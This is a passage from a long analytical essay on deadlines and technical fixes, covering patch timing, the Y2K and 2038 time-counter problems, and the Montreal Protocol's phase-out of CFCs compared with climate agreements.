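Suppose an untested patch has a 5 per cent chance of causing an outage, three days of testing would cut that to 1 per cent, and an outage does as much damage as a break-in. If attackers have a 1 per cent chance of breaking in each day, waiting three days adds about 3 percentage points of break-in risk and removes 4 points of outage risk, so the owner should test first. If AI raises the daily chance of a break-in to 3 per cent, the same wait adds almost 9 points, so the owner should install the patch at once, even though this makes an outage five times as likely. If AI also shortened testing to one day, testing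 first would be worthwhile again, because the wait would add only 3 points.

An owner who makes this calculation considers only its own losses. If thousands of organisations install the same faulty patch on the same day, they can all fail together, and each may depend on services the others provide. Installing the patch on a small share of computers first would reveal many faults before they spread. But the rest would have to wait, and when everyone has the same deadline, nobody has a reason to go first.

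A deadline also does not add staff. If a team can test and install ten patches a week and thirty arrive, it falls behind by twenty a week, whatever deadlines a regulator sets. It has to choose which patches to leave, as organisations did when they ranked their systems before 2000. CISA's catalogue helps with that choice by separating the flaws attackers are using from the much larger number they are not, which may be as useful as the deadlines it sets.

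### What makes a date credible

An organisation deciding whether to meet a deadline has to guess whether anyone will enforce it. Suppose being ready on time costs a site $50,000 more than changing later at its own pace, and losing its connection would cost $200,000. If the site thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of enforcement, ignoring the date has an expected cost of $40,000, so it waits. At 50 per cent, the expected cost rises to $100,000, so it gets ready. ARPANET's trial shutdowns could change a site's decision by making enforcement seem more likely, without changing the date or the penalty.

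The year 2000 problem had a certain date but uncertain consequences for missing it. When people set a deadline themselves, a law or contract often specifies the penalty, but the date may slip. Expecting a delay can also cause one. If most sites on a network expect its managers to postpone the deadline, few prepare. Enforcing the date would then shut down most of the network, so the managers postpone it.

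DARPA avoided this by granting exceptions one site at a time. An unprepared site could get more time, but it had to ask, often after losing its connection. Project Zero's grace period is similar, since a company gets it only if a patch is on the way. Extending a deadline for everyone rewards those who did nothing and leaves those who prepared on time with costs they could have put off. Governments that set dates for quantum-resistant encryption also have to choose between individual exceptions and a general extension when some agencies fall behind.

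A party also has more reason to meet a deadline when it would suffer from being late itself. A site that missed the ARPANET deadline lost its own connection, and a company with unrepaired programs in 2000 would have had errors in its own invoices. When the owner of a system leaves a flaw unrepaired, some of the harm falls on customers whose data it holds, so the owner has less reason to hurry unless somebody adds a penalty.

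The form of the penalty should depend on whether late or partial work is still useful. A patch installed a week late protects the computer from then on, and repairing half of an organisation's computers removes some of the risk. A penalty that grows with each day or month of delay, like the monthly fines Visa planned for banks with faulty card machines, gives people a reason to finish even after the deadline. The students in Bisin and Hyndman's study lost the whole payment when they missed a deadline, so they had no reason to complete that list afterwards.

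A half-finished protocol change is less useful. Postel warned sites that installing TCP/IP was not enough, because users also needed mail, file transfer and remote login to work over it. A firm cut-off makes more sense for such changes, if everyone affected can get a working replacement beforehand. Cerf's years of work on the software had made that possible before the managers set their date. Without it, the managers could still have cut off every site that used NCP, but those sites would have had nothing to switch to.

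## What makes a fix simple enough

ARPANET sites that missed their deadline at least had working software to install. "Simple" can describe several properties of such a repair, and these don't always occur together.

### The parts of simplicity

A repair is easier when engineers know what causes the harm and when the repair is local, meaning that an owner can change one part without changing everything connected to it. *A Tale of Two Thousands*, a Communications of the ACM column written just after the date change, argues that programmers could have made the year 2000 repair far more local. If each program had handled its dates in one place, they could have changed the format once rather than having to search through the whole program.

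Owners also benefit if they can check the repair before the harm is expected, and if a partial repair gives partial protection. Removing the lead from half of a country's petrol cuts the lead in its exhaust fumes by roughly half, but changing half the locks on a building doesn't keep burglars out.

Some repairs last, while others have to be repeated. A corrected program stays correct until somebody changes it, but a town that clears mosquitoes from a marsh has to do it again the next year. Repairs also stop working when an opponent adapts to them. A spam filter, for example, works until senders learn what it blocks.

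A job can be simple in all these ways and still be enormous. In the forum discussion *Y2K*, one participant suggested that each system had needed only a few days or weeks of work. Another replied that Deloitte had rented an aircraft hangar just to house its consultants for General Motors in Europe. Both can be right, because if 10,000 programs each need five days, the total is 50,000 working days, or more than 200 years for one person.

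A larger fix is also more likely to contain mistakes. If each correction has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, a company that makes 1,000 of them has about a 37 per cent chance of getting them all right (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The Communications of the ACM column notes that many year 2000 repairs introduced new faults.

### Vaccination and reading

The physicist Alvin Weinberg argued in 1967 that engineering could sometimes deal with social problems better than attempts to change people's behaviour. According to Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?*, Weinberg wanted quick fixes to relieve the most urgent problems while people worked out more complete solutions. This leaves open which problems suit quick fixes.

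Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for deciding in *Three Rules for Technological Fixes*, a 2008 essay in *Nature*. They compared vaccination, which has greatly reduced disease, with teaching children to read, where a century of research has produced no compelling evidence of better results. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out the rules as follows:

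1. The technology must largely embody the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution. A vaccine contains almost everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. A reading method depends much more on how people use it.
2. People must be able to judge the effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Doctors, parents, schools, insurers and regulators can then coordinate, because they can all see that the vaccine works. No reading method has won such wide or lasting agreement.
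3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccine researchers have had one for more than two centuries, while reading researchers are still trying to explain how children learn.

To fix a problem, people need a technique that reliably works, but they don't need a full theory of the problem. The first vaccine, for example, came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom. When a problem doesn't meet the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson recommend presenting research on it as a long-term search with a significant chance of failure.

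Sarewitz later applied the same reasoning to the COVID-19 pandemic in *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021). The benefit of a mask depends on its material, how people wear it, how close they stand and how the virus travels through the air, so people could keep disagreeing about masks more easily than about vaccines. Sarewitz called vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar".

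The year 2000 repairs fit the rules well. The corrected code solved the problem by itself, owners could test it by setting a clock forward, and toolmakers had a standard task to automate, which is why the price per line fell so far. Nobody has a dependable method for alignment, so it is closer to the problem of teaching reading.

But unleaded petrol fits the rules too, because it removes the cause of the harm and chemists can measure lead in air and blood. Adoption was still slow. Sarewitz argued that technologies that meet the rules are better at overcoming political and organisational obstacles. That may be true on average, but the rules are a better guide to whether research will produce a fix than to whether people will adopt it.

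The evidence for the rules is also thin. Sarewitz and Nelson chose one success and one failure whose outcomes they already knew, and vaccination differs from teaching in many other ways. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016), who analysed the rules formally, describe them as a broad heuristic and propose using them to screen technologies at one stage of a longer decision. That seems about right, since the rules do not cover how many machines need the fix or whether an opponent will respond to it.

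### Objections to technological fixes

Other critics object to the whole idea of a technological fix. The historian Johnston (2018) argues that engineering alone cannot solve modern problems over the long term, because people's goals vary and keep changing. Johnston wants designers to consider people who gain nothing from a fix, including future generations. Jasanoff (2021), in *The Dangerous Appeal of Tech*, contrasts US subsidies for vaccine makers with decades of underinvestment in elder care and nursing homes. Vaccines can protect nursing home residents without correcting that underinvestment.

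People may also disagree about what a technology is supposed to achieve. Pielke's *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* contrasts eyeglasses, which hardly anyone objects to, with nuclear power, which remains deeply contested. A reactor can generate electricity as intended without settling the argument about waste or accidents.

These objections are weaker when the problem is a faulty clock, because nobody disputes what time it should show. But repairing the fault may not change the habits that caused it. Programmers kept taking shortcuts with dates after 2000, and one much older shortcut is due to fail in 2038.

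### A counter that runs out

The operating system Unix and its descendants, including Linux, measure time by counting the seconds since the start of 1 January 1970. Many programs store the count as a signed 32-bit integer, a number made of 32 binary digits, one of which shows whether it is positive or negative. The largest number that fits is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, which the count will reach at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, the stored count will become −2,147,483,648, which a program will read as 20:45:52 on 13 December 1901.

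Some programs have already failed because of this. The web server program AOLserver gave certain database requests a time limit of one billion seconds so that they would effectively never expire. From 13 May 2006, a billion seconds ahead was later than the counter could represent. The program calculated that these requests had expired in 1901 or soon after, and it crashed.

The remedy is to store the count in 64 bits, which is enough for about 292 billion years. Most new computers already do this. An easier method keeps the 32 bits but stops using one for the sign, so the count lasts until February 2106. Like the windows that programmers used before 2000, this method limits the range of dates, because the program can no longer store any date before 1970.

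Other counters will run out. APNIC's *The last time* (2026) lists the one in the protocol that computers use to set their clocks over a network, which runs out in February 2036, and the one in an older Apple file system, which runs out in February 2040.

### Why the repair is not local

A 64-bit count takes up eight bytes instead of four, so whatever comes after it in a record has to move. Suppose one program sends another a four-byte time followed by a four-byte file size. If only the sender switches to eight-byte times, the receiver will read the second half of the time as the file size. On most processors that half will be zero until 2106, so every file will look empty.

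The two programs, and any others that use the same record, therefore have to change together. A developer who worked on the repair wrote in *Solving the Year 2038 problem in the Linux kernel* that the problem "is really about interfaces between layers". The kernel, the core of the operating system, connects programs to the hardware. One of its file systems, ext4, could already store dates after 2038 on 32-bit computers, but the layer above it could not pass them on. Repairing one layer did not help users until the others were ready.

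Stored data is harder to change than programs, because old files and disks keep their format. *Themis* (2026), which describes a tool for testing file systems, reports that when a clock went past the limit on a disk with an old version of the ext2 format, the system recorded every later time as the last moment the counter can hold. Two versions of a file saved a year apart after that point would carry the same time, so a backup program could not use the times to identify the newer one.

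A new computer does not solve this problem. Bergmann explains in *The end of an Era* that anything with a fixed 32-bit time in its data format stays broken even when the programs and the processor use 64 bits. Some software will also appear to work after the change but fail in 2038 because it copies the 64-bit time into a 32-bit space somewhere.

### Linux and Debian

Arnd Bergmann led much of the kernel repair. In 2014, when more than 1,000 of the kernel's files referred to the old time formats, he and a colleague, John Stultz, hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the work took nearly six years. They gave simple changes to interns and new staff. One of them, Deepa Dinamani, went on to contribute hundreds of changes, including some of the most important.

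The developers changed the central file-handling code in small steps because changing it all at once, as ARPANET's managers had done with their protocol, might have introduced faults. This made the job more complicated, and they rewrote some parts many times. Their last change, in 2020, took little work and made the repair last by hiding the old time format from other kernel code, so that nobody could start using it there again.

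The libraries that ordinary programs use to communicate with the kernel came next. In *The future of 32-bit support in the kernel*, Corbet (2025) reports from a talk by Bergmann that one common C library was ready in 2020 and another, the GNU C Library, a year later.

Debian, a volunteer project that packages Linux with thousands of other programs, had to rebuild much of its collection. According to the project's plan, which xeno74 reposted in the forum thread *Debian*, 6,429 of its 35,960 packages (18 per cent) used the time format. Libraries that exchanged time values with other programs had to change together. Langasek (2024) told the developers that this meant renaming more than 1,200 library packages.

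The result, Debian 13, came out in 2025. Its release notes list one exception to the new format, the version for old 32-bit PCs. That version is mainly for running old software, which the repair would have broken. Debian also warns owners of other 32-bit machines to rebuild any outside software and check it for "possibly silent data loss".

Corbet reports that many packages still had faults, and that programs using one low-level function had about a 50 per cent chance of handling time correctly. Bergmann did not expect any 32-bit desktop system to survive 2038. This is a limited problem because Linux desktops moved to 64 bits about 20 years ago, but industrial equipment changes much more slowly.

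### Equipment that outlasts its software

Jonno (2012), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, described in *The end of the word in 2038* a control system then in development that used the 32-bit count. The company planned to make the system for 15 to 20 years, and each machine should last another 15 to 20, so the last machines would wear out between 2042 and 2052. Jonno wrote that the engineers all knew about the fault, but the managers "either don't care or don't understand". This is one anonymous account, but the managers' indifference is easy to explain, because they could save money at once by leaving the fault in place and their customers would not find it for 26 years.

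Manufacturers therefore face a deadline much earlier than 2038. A machine built to last 15 years and never updated had to be safe if it left the factory after January 2023. For a machine built to last 20 years, the date was January 2018, two years before the kernel repair was finished. Risky Business' *The looming epochalypse* argues that governments should already have issued guidance or rules, because factories are now making devices that will still be running in 2038.

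Manufacturers have responded differently. When customers asked the automation company B&R about the problem, Filipe replied in *Year 2038 problem in the context of Automation Runtime* that the current version of its control software was safe but that "a fix for AR 4.x", the older version, "is not planned". Schneider Electric's *Does Vijeo Designer and EcoStruxure Operator Terminal Expert Runtime have the year 2038 limitation?* confirms that two of the company's operator-panel programs have the fault but does not offer a repair.

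WAGO, another automation company, has issued new software for its controllers. CERT@VDE first published its security notice, *WAGO* (2025), in April 2025. In August 2026 it removed one generation of devices from the list and changed which software version it listed as containing the fix, so owners who had read only the first notice would have had to check again.

Petrol stations use electronic gauges to measure the fuel in their tanks and detect leaks. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55067* (2025), when the clock in one model, made by Veeder-Root, passes the limit, staff can't log in or see past records, and leak detection is disrupted. CISA reported in its notice on the fault that Veeder-Root had promised a repair but not yet released it. A competitor, Dover Fueling Solutions, had released updates for its own gauges.

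### Attackers and the date

Unlike the year 2000 fault, the 2038 fault may attract attackers. Many devices now set their clocks from satellite signals or over a network, and an attacker who fakes the signal can set a device's clock to 2038 at any time. SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem* describes warnings about this from two researchers, Trey Darley and Pedro Umbelino. Umbelino found hundreds of thousands of devices on the internet that might have the fault, and confirmed it in products including cars, routers, printers and alarms.

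The main advantage of an intrinsic deadline is that owners know how long they have, and they lose it if an attacker can choose the date. But the attacker can't easily undo the repair. Once a device stores and handles time correctly in 64 bits, moving its clock to 2038 no longer triggers the fault. CISA knew of no attacks that had used the faults in Veeder-Root's gauges.

Darley and Umbelino have used the threat of attack to get faults repaired sooner. Manufacturers can put off repairing a fault that will appear in 2038, but they already have procedures for ranking and repairing security flaws. Treating the fault as a security flaw led to the official notices about fuel gauges.

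Sources disagree about how large the remaining problem is. Umbelino told SecurityWeek that there were probably 1,000 times more connected systems than in 2000, and that the challenge would be greater than that of the year 2000 repairs. hack.lu's *2038 is gonna be epoch!* (2025), the outline of a talk by the two researchers, says that people will have to pull a lot of equipment "out of the ground" and test it in a laboratory. But APNIC expects little disruption if operators move to 64-bit time well in advance.

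The number of connected systems is a poor measure of the danger, since many have 64-bit clocks or make no important use of the date. Forecasters similarly overestimated embedded chip failures before 2000. But they corrected that estimate only after extensive testing, and nobody has yet tested equipment for the 2038 fault on nearly that scale. APNIC's forecast also assumes that operators will do the work, which is in doubt.

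### What the date has achieved so far

The 2038 problem has an exact date and a known fix, but few owners feel pressure to act. A fairly small group repaired the Linux kernel 18 years early, and everyone who installs a new version benefits. Device makers have done less, because each has to repair its own products and some would rather sell new ones.

It is too early to call the 2038 repairs a failure. At the end of 2026, the deadline is about 11 years away, and the work is well ahead of the year 2000 repairs at the same stage. In late 1988, hardly anyone had started on those. But organisations fixed most of their year 2000 faults in a rush at the end, and that will be harder with devices that nobody can update remotely.

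### Cheap tests

Owners can set most clocks forward to 2038 to see what fails, as they did for 2000. One participant in the *Y2K* discussion thought such tests had been the decisive factor in the year 2000 repairs. The discussion also contrasted this with COVID-19, where politicians might have acted differently if, on 1 March 2020, they had been able to see the coming lockdowns and deaths.

A test of this kind lets the owner watch what happens instead of arguing about forecasts. If the door locks fail when the clock reaches midnight during the test, a manager still has to explain why, even one who distrusts consultants or thinks other companies' systems are worse.

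Another participant thought the difference came from how much time people had and how long the work had to continue. Companies had about three years to budget for the year 2000 repairs, hire people and fit the work around other jobs, and they had to do most of it only once. Governments had about three weeks to respond to COVID-19 in March 2020, and then had to keep their measures going indefinitely. Because the cases differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show that testing was decisive.

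The history of the year 2000 problem also casts some doubt on the claim. Programmers could have tested their systems by setting the clocks forward in the 1970s or 1980s, but few did until the date was close. Programmers can run the same test for the 2038 problem now, and few have. Being able to test a system makes little difference until its owner has a reason to run the test, such as an approaching date. Without a deadline, many owners leave a known software flaw unrepaired for months, even though they can often scan for it in minutes.

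Tests also miss some faults. After midnight on 31 December 1999, an automated radio station in New Zealand kept playing the 11 p.m. news bulletin, because it chose the bulletin with the highest date and 99 is greater than 00. A test would have revealed this only if someone had checked which bulletin was playing.

The argument is more convincing as a claim about cost. Suppose five of a company's 100 devices have the fault, but the company doesn't know which. A failure costs $10,000 and a replacement $1,000. Doing nothing costs $50,000 and replacing every device costs $100,000, so the company does nothing. If it can test each device for $50, it spends $5,000 on tests and $5,000 on replacements, and saves $40,000. If someone has to remove each device and take it to a laboratory for $500, tests and replacements cost $55,000, and the company is better off waiting for the failures.

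Sharing results can make even the expensive test worthwhile. If the 100 devices are of 20 models, five of each, and every device of one model has the fault, the company needs to test only one device per model. Testing then costs 20 × $500 = $10,000, and replacements cost another $5,000. If the manufacturers or other owners have already published their results, the company pays only for the replacements.

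## Who pays and who gains: the ozone layer, leaded petrol and climate

An owner who could pay for a laboratory test and publish the result has a reason to let someone else do it first. The strength of that temptation depends on how the parties' efforts combine.

### How efforts combine

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the main possibilities in 1983. Scott Barrett, who later ran the threshold experiments with Dannenberg, applied them to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

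For some problems, only the sum of all efforts matters. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. Suppose each of ten countries can spend $3 billion to cut its emissions, and each cut is worth $1 billion to every country. If all ten act, each pays $3 billion and gains $10 billion. But a country's own cut brings it only $1 billion, so each does better by leaving the cuts to the others. A country may still act alone if it keeps enough of the benefit. If one of the ten gained $4 billion from its own cut, it would pay the $3 billion whatever the others did.

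In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the party that does least. Hirshleifer imagined a round island where each family maintains the sea wall on its own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so a family that neglects its wall floods itself and everyone else. Each family therefore has little reason to free-ride, but also no reason to build higher than its neighbours. Safety depends on trust and on whether the poorest family can afford its wall. If it can't, the richer families may do best to pay for it. Barrett's example is smallpox, where no country could safely stop vaccinating until every country was free of the disease.

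Other problems need a single best effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe. A country with enough at stake will do the work and let the rest free-ride, but if several could do it, each may wait for another. Similarly, a small group repaired the Linux kernel once for every user.

Most large repairs depend both on many parties acting together and on what one party can do alone. Protecting the ozone layer required all the large producers to cut their emissions, but a company that invented a good substitute made the cuts easier for everyone.

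### When one party's repair tips another

In a series of papers that began in 2003, Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther studied how one party's failure to take precautions can reduce what others gain from taking them. One of their examples was the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103, in which the bomb was in a bag transferred from another flight. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags is still exposed to bags from airlines that don't.

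Suppose a company can repair its systems for $8 million. If it does nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that they will fail and cost it $100 million. Whether or not it makes the repair, there is also a 30 per cent chance that a supplier's failure will shut it down and cause the same loss. The repair helps only if the suppliers keep working, so it is worth 0.10 × 0.70 × $100 million = $7 million, and the company doesn't make it. If its largest suppliers repair their systems and the 30 per cent falls to 10 per cent, the same repair is worth $9 million and the company goes ahead. The repair also makes its customers safer, which may persuade some of them to act too.

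Heal and Kunreuther called this tipping. Because of it, a regulator may need to persuade only the few parties whose protection matters most to the rest. The effect depends on each party being able to suffer the loss only once. Protection by others can also reduce the incentive to protect oneself. When most people around someone are vaccinated, that person has less to gain from a vaccine.

### A hazard without a date

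Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard coolant in refrigerators, and manufacturers also used them in spray cans, insulating foam and solvents for electronics. They don't burn, are barely toxic, and hardly anything in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that the gases would therefore drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, which absorbs radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react again, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

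CFCs survive for decades, so they keep damaging the ozone layer long after emissions stop. Each year of delay made the damage somewhat worse, but there was no intrinsic deadline after which action would no longer help.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and then interest faded. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. No model had predicted this. Governments committed themselves to cutting CFCs when they signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before anyone had proved what caused the Antarctic loss. Scientists announced the first strong measurements linking it to chlorine two weeks later.

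### Why the largest producer changed sides

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, but it fought regulation for the next decade. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s and cut back the search around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. The substitutes would have cost several times as much, so customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were cheap.

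In 1986 DuPont told its customers that CFC substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The main American industry group also supported an international limit. A limit only in the United States would have shifted sales to foreign competitors, whereas an international one would have made every producer's customers look for substitutes.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs. Many companies could make CFCs, which brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, but few had the laboratories to develop replacements. Profit alone can't explain the timing, though. In early March 1988 DuPont told three US senators that it saw no need for a rapid end to CFCs. Later that month a NASA-led panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont announced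 that it would stop making CFCs. The evidence had made continued production harder to defend in public and in court, and the treaty had made leaving the business less costly.

### What the United States expected to gain

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the treaty would bring the country about $3,575 billion in benefits and cost it $21 billion. Most of the benefits were avoided deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. If the United States alone made the same cuts, it would still gain $1,373 billion.

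These figures depend heavily on how the EPA valued a life and how little it discounted the distant future. But the conclusion would hold even if the EPA had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, because acting alone would still have brought roughly $27 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this central to his explanation. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he argues that the United States and several other important countries gained from cutting CFCs whatever the rest did, and many started before they had to. Ozone was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by leaving the work to others. The treaty still mattered to these countries. The United States, for example, stood to gain more than twice as much if others joined.

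### Dates that moved closer

The treaty set a series of imposed deadlines for consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. For the richer countries, negotiators tightened them twice within five years:

| Agreement | Limits on CFCs in richer countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | No increase from 1989, 20% less from 1993, 50% less from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% less from 1995, 85% less from 1997, none from 2000 |
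| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% less from 1994, none from 1996 |

The CFC deadlines were moved earlier, whereas imposed deadlines more often slip. This happened partly because the scientific findings became more worrying and partly because the early limits had made substitutes worth developing. Electronics companies had called CFC solvents indispensable, but several found they could clean circuit boards with other liquids or change the soldering so the boards needed no cleaning. Companies that had invested in substitutes also had a reason to want CFCs gone sooner.

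The limits applied to five CFCs together, weighted by how much ozone each destroys. A country could therefore start with the uses that were easiest to replace. Partial progress also helped, because every tonne kept out of the air reduced the damage.

Negotiators have had to revise the list of chemicals as well as the dates. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) describes how manufacturers replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which do less harm to ozone, and then with HFCs, which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments extended the treaty to HFCs through the Kigali Amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all members met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). In July 2026 the Secretariat was still urging 25 countries to ratify the amendment.

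### Trade limits and a fund

A treaty that binds only its members gives factories a reason to move to countries outside it. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by restricting trade with non-members. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and later they also could not import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract CFC exports to non-members when calculating its own consumption, so those exports counted against its allowance.

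These rules put more pressure on outsiders as more countries joined. Suppose joining costs a country $10 million more than it directly gains, and each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider $200,000. With 30 members, staying out costs $6 million, so the country stays out. With 60, it costs $12 million, so the country joins, which makes staying out more costly for the rest. Barrett regards this kind of tipping as one of the treaty's main achievements. The negotiators also made sure that no country would be bound as part of a small group, by having the treaty take effect only once at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

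Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem and wanted refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years, but China and India stayed out, and their future emissions could have cancelled much of the other countries' cuts. In London in 1990, the richer countries agreed to create a fund to pay the extra cost of switching, just as the richer families on Hirshleifer's island found it worthwhile to pay for their neighbours' walls. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

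The fund still operates. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the three years from 2027, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### A secret producer

Every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. Somebody was making it again, and Montzka's team calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, after 2012.

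The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam manufacturers, and many admitted that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase in global CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China stepped up inspections, and global emissions soon fell back to about their earlier level.

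The episode shows why a problem is easier to fix when the harm depends only on total emissions. A few lawbreakers did some damage but did not undo everyone else's work, whereas in a weakest-link problem they would have. It also shows how much enforcement depended on luck, since the stations happened to be downwind of the factories. Even so, the finding took about six years to appear, and researchers never located the source of the rest of the increase.

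Scientists may find the next treaty violation harder to detect. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations in regions with few, but could not agree on how to run them. They also considered a mismatch between countries' reports on HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and atmospheric measurements. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

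### The ozone layer now

Members have phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. The UN-backed scientific assessment appears every four years. The newest, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is available as an executive summary, and the full report is due at the end of the year. The recovery dates that agencies and journalists quoted during 2026 come from the 2022 edition. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives those dates: ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole appeared.

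The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress, because weather also affects it. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air over the pole cold. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, reported that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak. Scientists can make that estimate because they can measure the chlorine, whereas defenders of the Y2K computer repairs had no comparable measurement.

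One gap in the treaty is its exemption for feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators assumed that their use would decline and that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions would delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. The study evidently starts from a later recovery date than WMO's 2040, so the length of the delay is more useful than the new date.

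Members could close the gap, but at their 2025 meeting they postponed a decision on feedstocks, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Unlike the makers of spray cans, companies that use feedstocks often can't make their product with another chemical.

### Kyoto and after

In 1997 governments imposed a similar deadline for cutting greenhouse gases. Under the Kyoto Protocol, richer countries agreed to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. The United States never ratified the treaty, China had no obligation to cut, and global emissions kept growing.

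Sunstein lists seven similarities between ozone depletion and climate change, including long-lived gases, harm to future generations and the need for many countries to act. He attributes the different results mainly to what the United States expected to gain. A well-known model by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the country about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. Sunstein argues that American officials of both parties believed Kyoto was a bad deal and acted on that belief. He does not endorse the model's numbers himself, and he thinks a better-designed climate agreement would be worth having.

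Britain's record supports his argument. Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit ozone-depleting substances, but actively supported limits on greenhouse gases. If some countries were simply greener than others, the same country should have been more willing to act in both cases.

Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. He also thought Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause it and how much more people must do in response. The first objection weakens Sunstein's numbers more than his explanation, because politicians can act on a bad estimate. The second supports his explanation, because changing more activities costs more.

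The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target. Over the next five years, new policies cut about 1 °C from projected warming. Policies adopted since then have cut nothing more, according to a Climate Action Tracker report covered in *5 years of fighting climate change haven't done much and stronger targets are needed* (Fraser, Borenstein and colleagues, 2026). Even if every country keeps its promises, the report projects 2.6 °C of warming by 2100. The UN Environment Programme now calls a temporary breach of the 1.5 °C limit "inevitable" (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2026).

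### Why companies took precautions for 2000

Phillimore and Davison give several reasons why opponents of climate precautions backed the year 2000 repairs, which Davison later discussed with Slate. The year 2000 problem was a single event, so the work would end. It affected an industry that already replaced its products every few years, and repairing the fault mostly meant replacing them sooner. Companies also got better systems from the work.

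Davison thought the most important difference was cultural, because people treated the date fault as "a simple design error", while arguments about climate change became arguments about how people should live, eat and travel. Julien Emile-Geay, an earth scientist, similarly says in USC Dornsife's *Panic like it's 1999* that the contrast "has everything to do with what we are asking people to change".

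The ozone case casts some doubt on this. Environmentalists attacked spray cans in the 1970s as a symbol of careless consumption, and industry answered that the science was speculative. The argument faded once people could buy a spray can with a different propellant. Moral disputes may last longer when the remedy is expensive. If so, they are partly a result of the difference Davison wants to explain.

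*Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, which discusses the millennium bug alongside terrorism, gives a more hostile account. It argues that people now ask only whether a harm is possible, not how likely it is. That might help explain the overspending before 2000, but the same culture should then have produced an equally energetic response to climate change.

Who profits from the remedy explains more of the difference between the year 2000 problem and climate change. Computer companies and consultants made money selling the year 2000 repairs, whereas coal and oil companies lose customers when countries cut emissions.

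### Was ozone an easy case?

Critics of the comparison say the ozone treaty succeeded because its task was easy. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and the largest consumer gained from acting alone. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) contrasts this with global warming, which requires changes to "virtually every aspect of economic activity".

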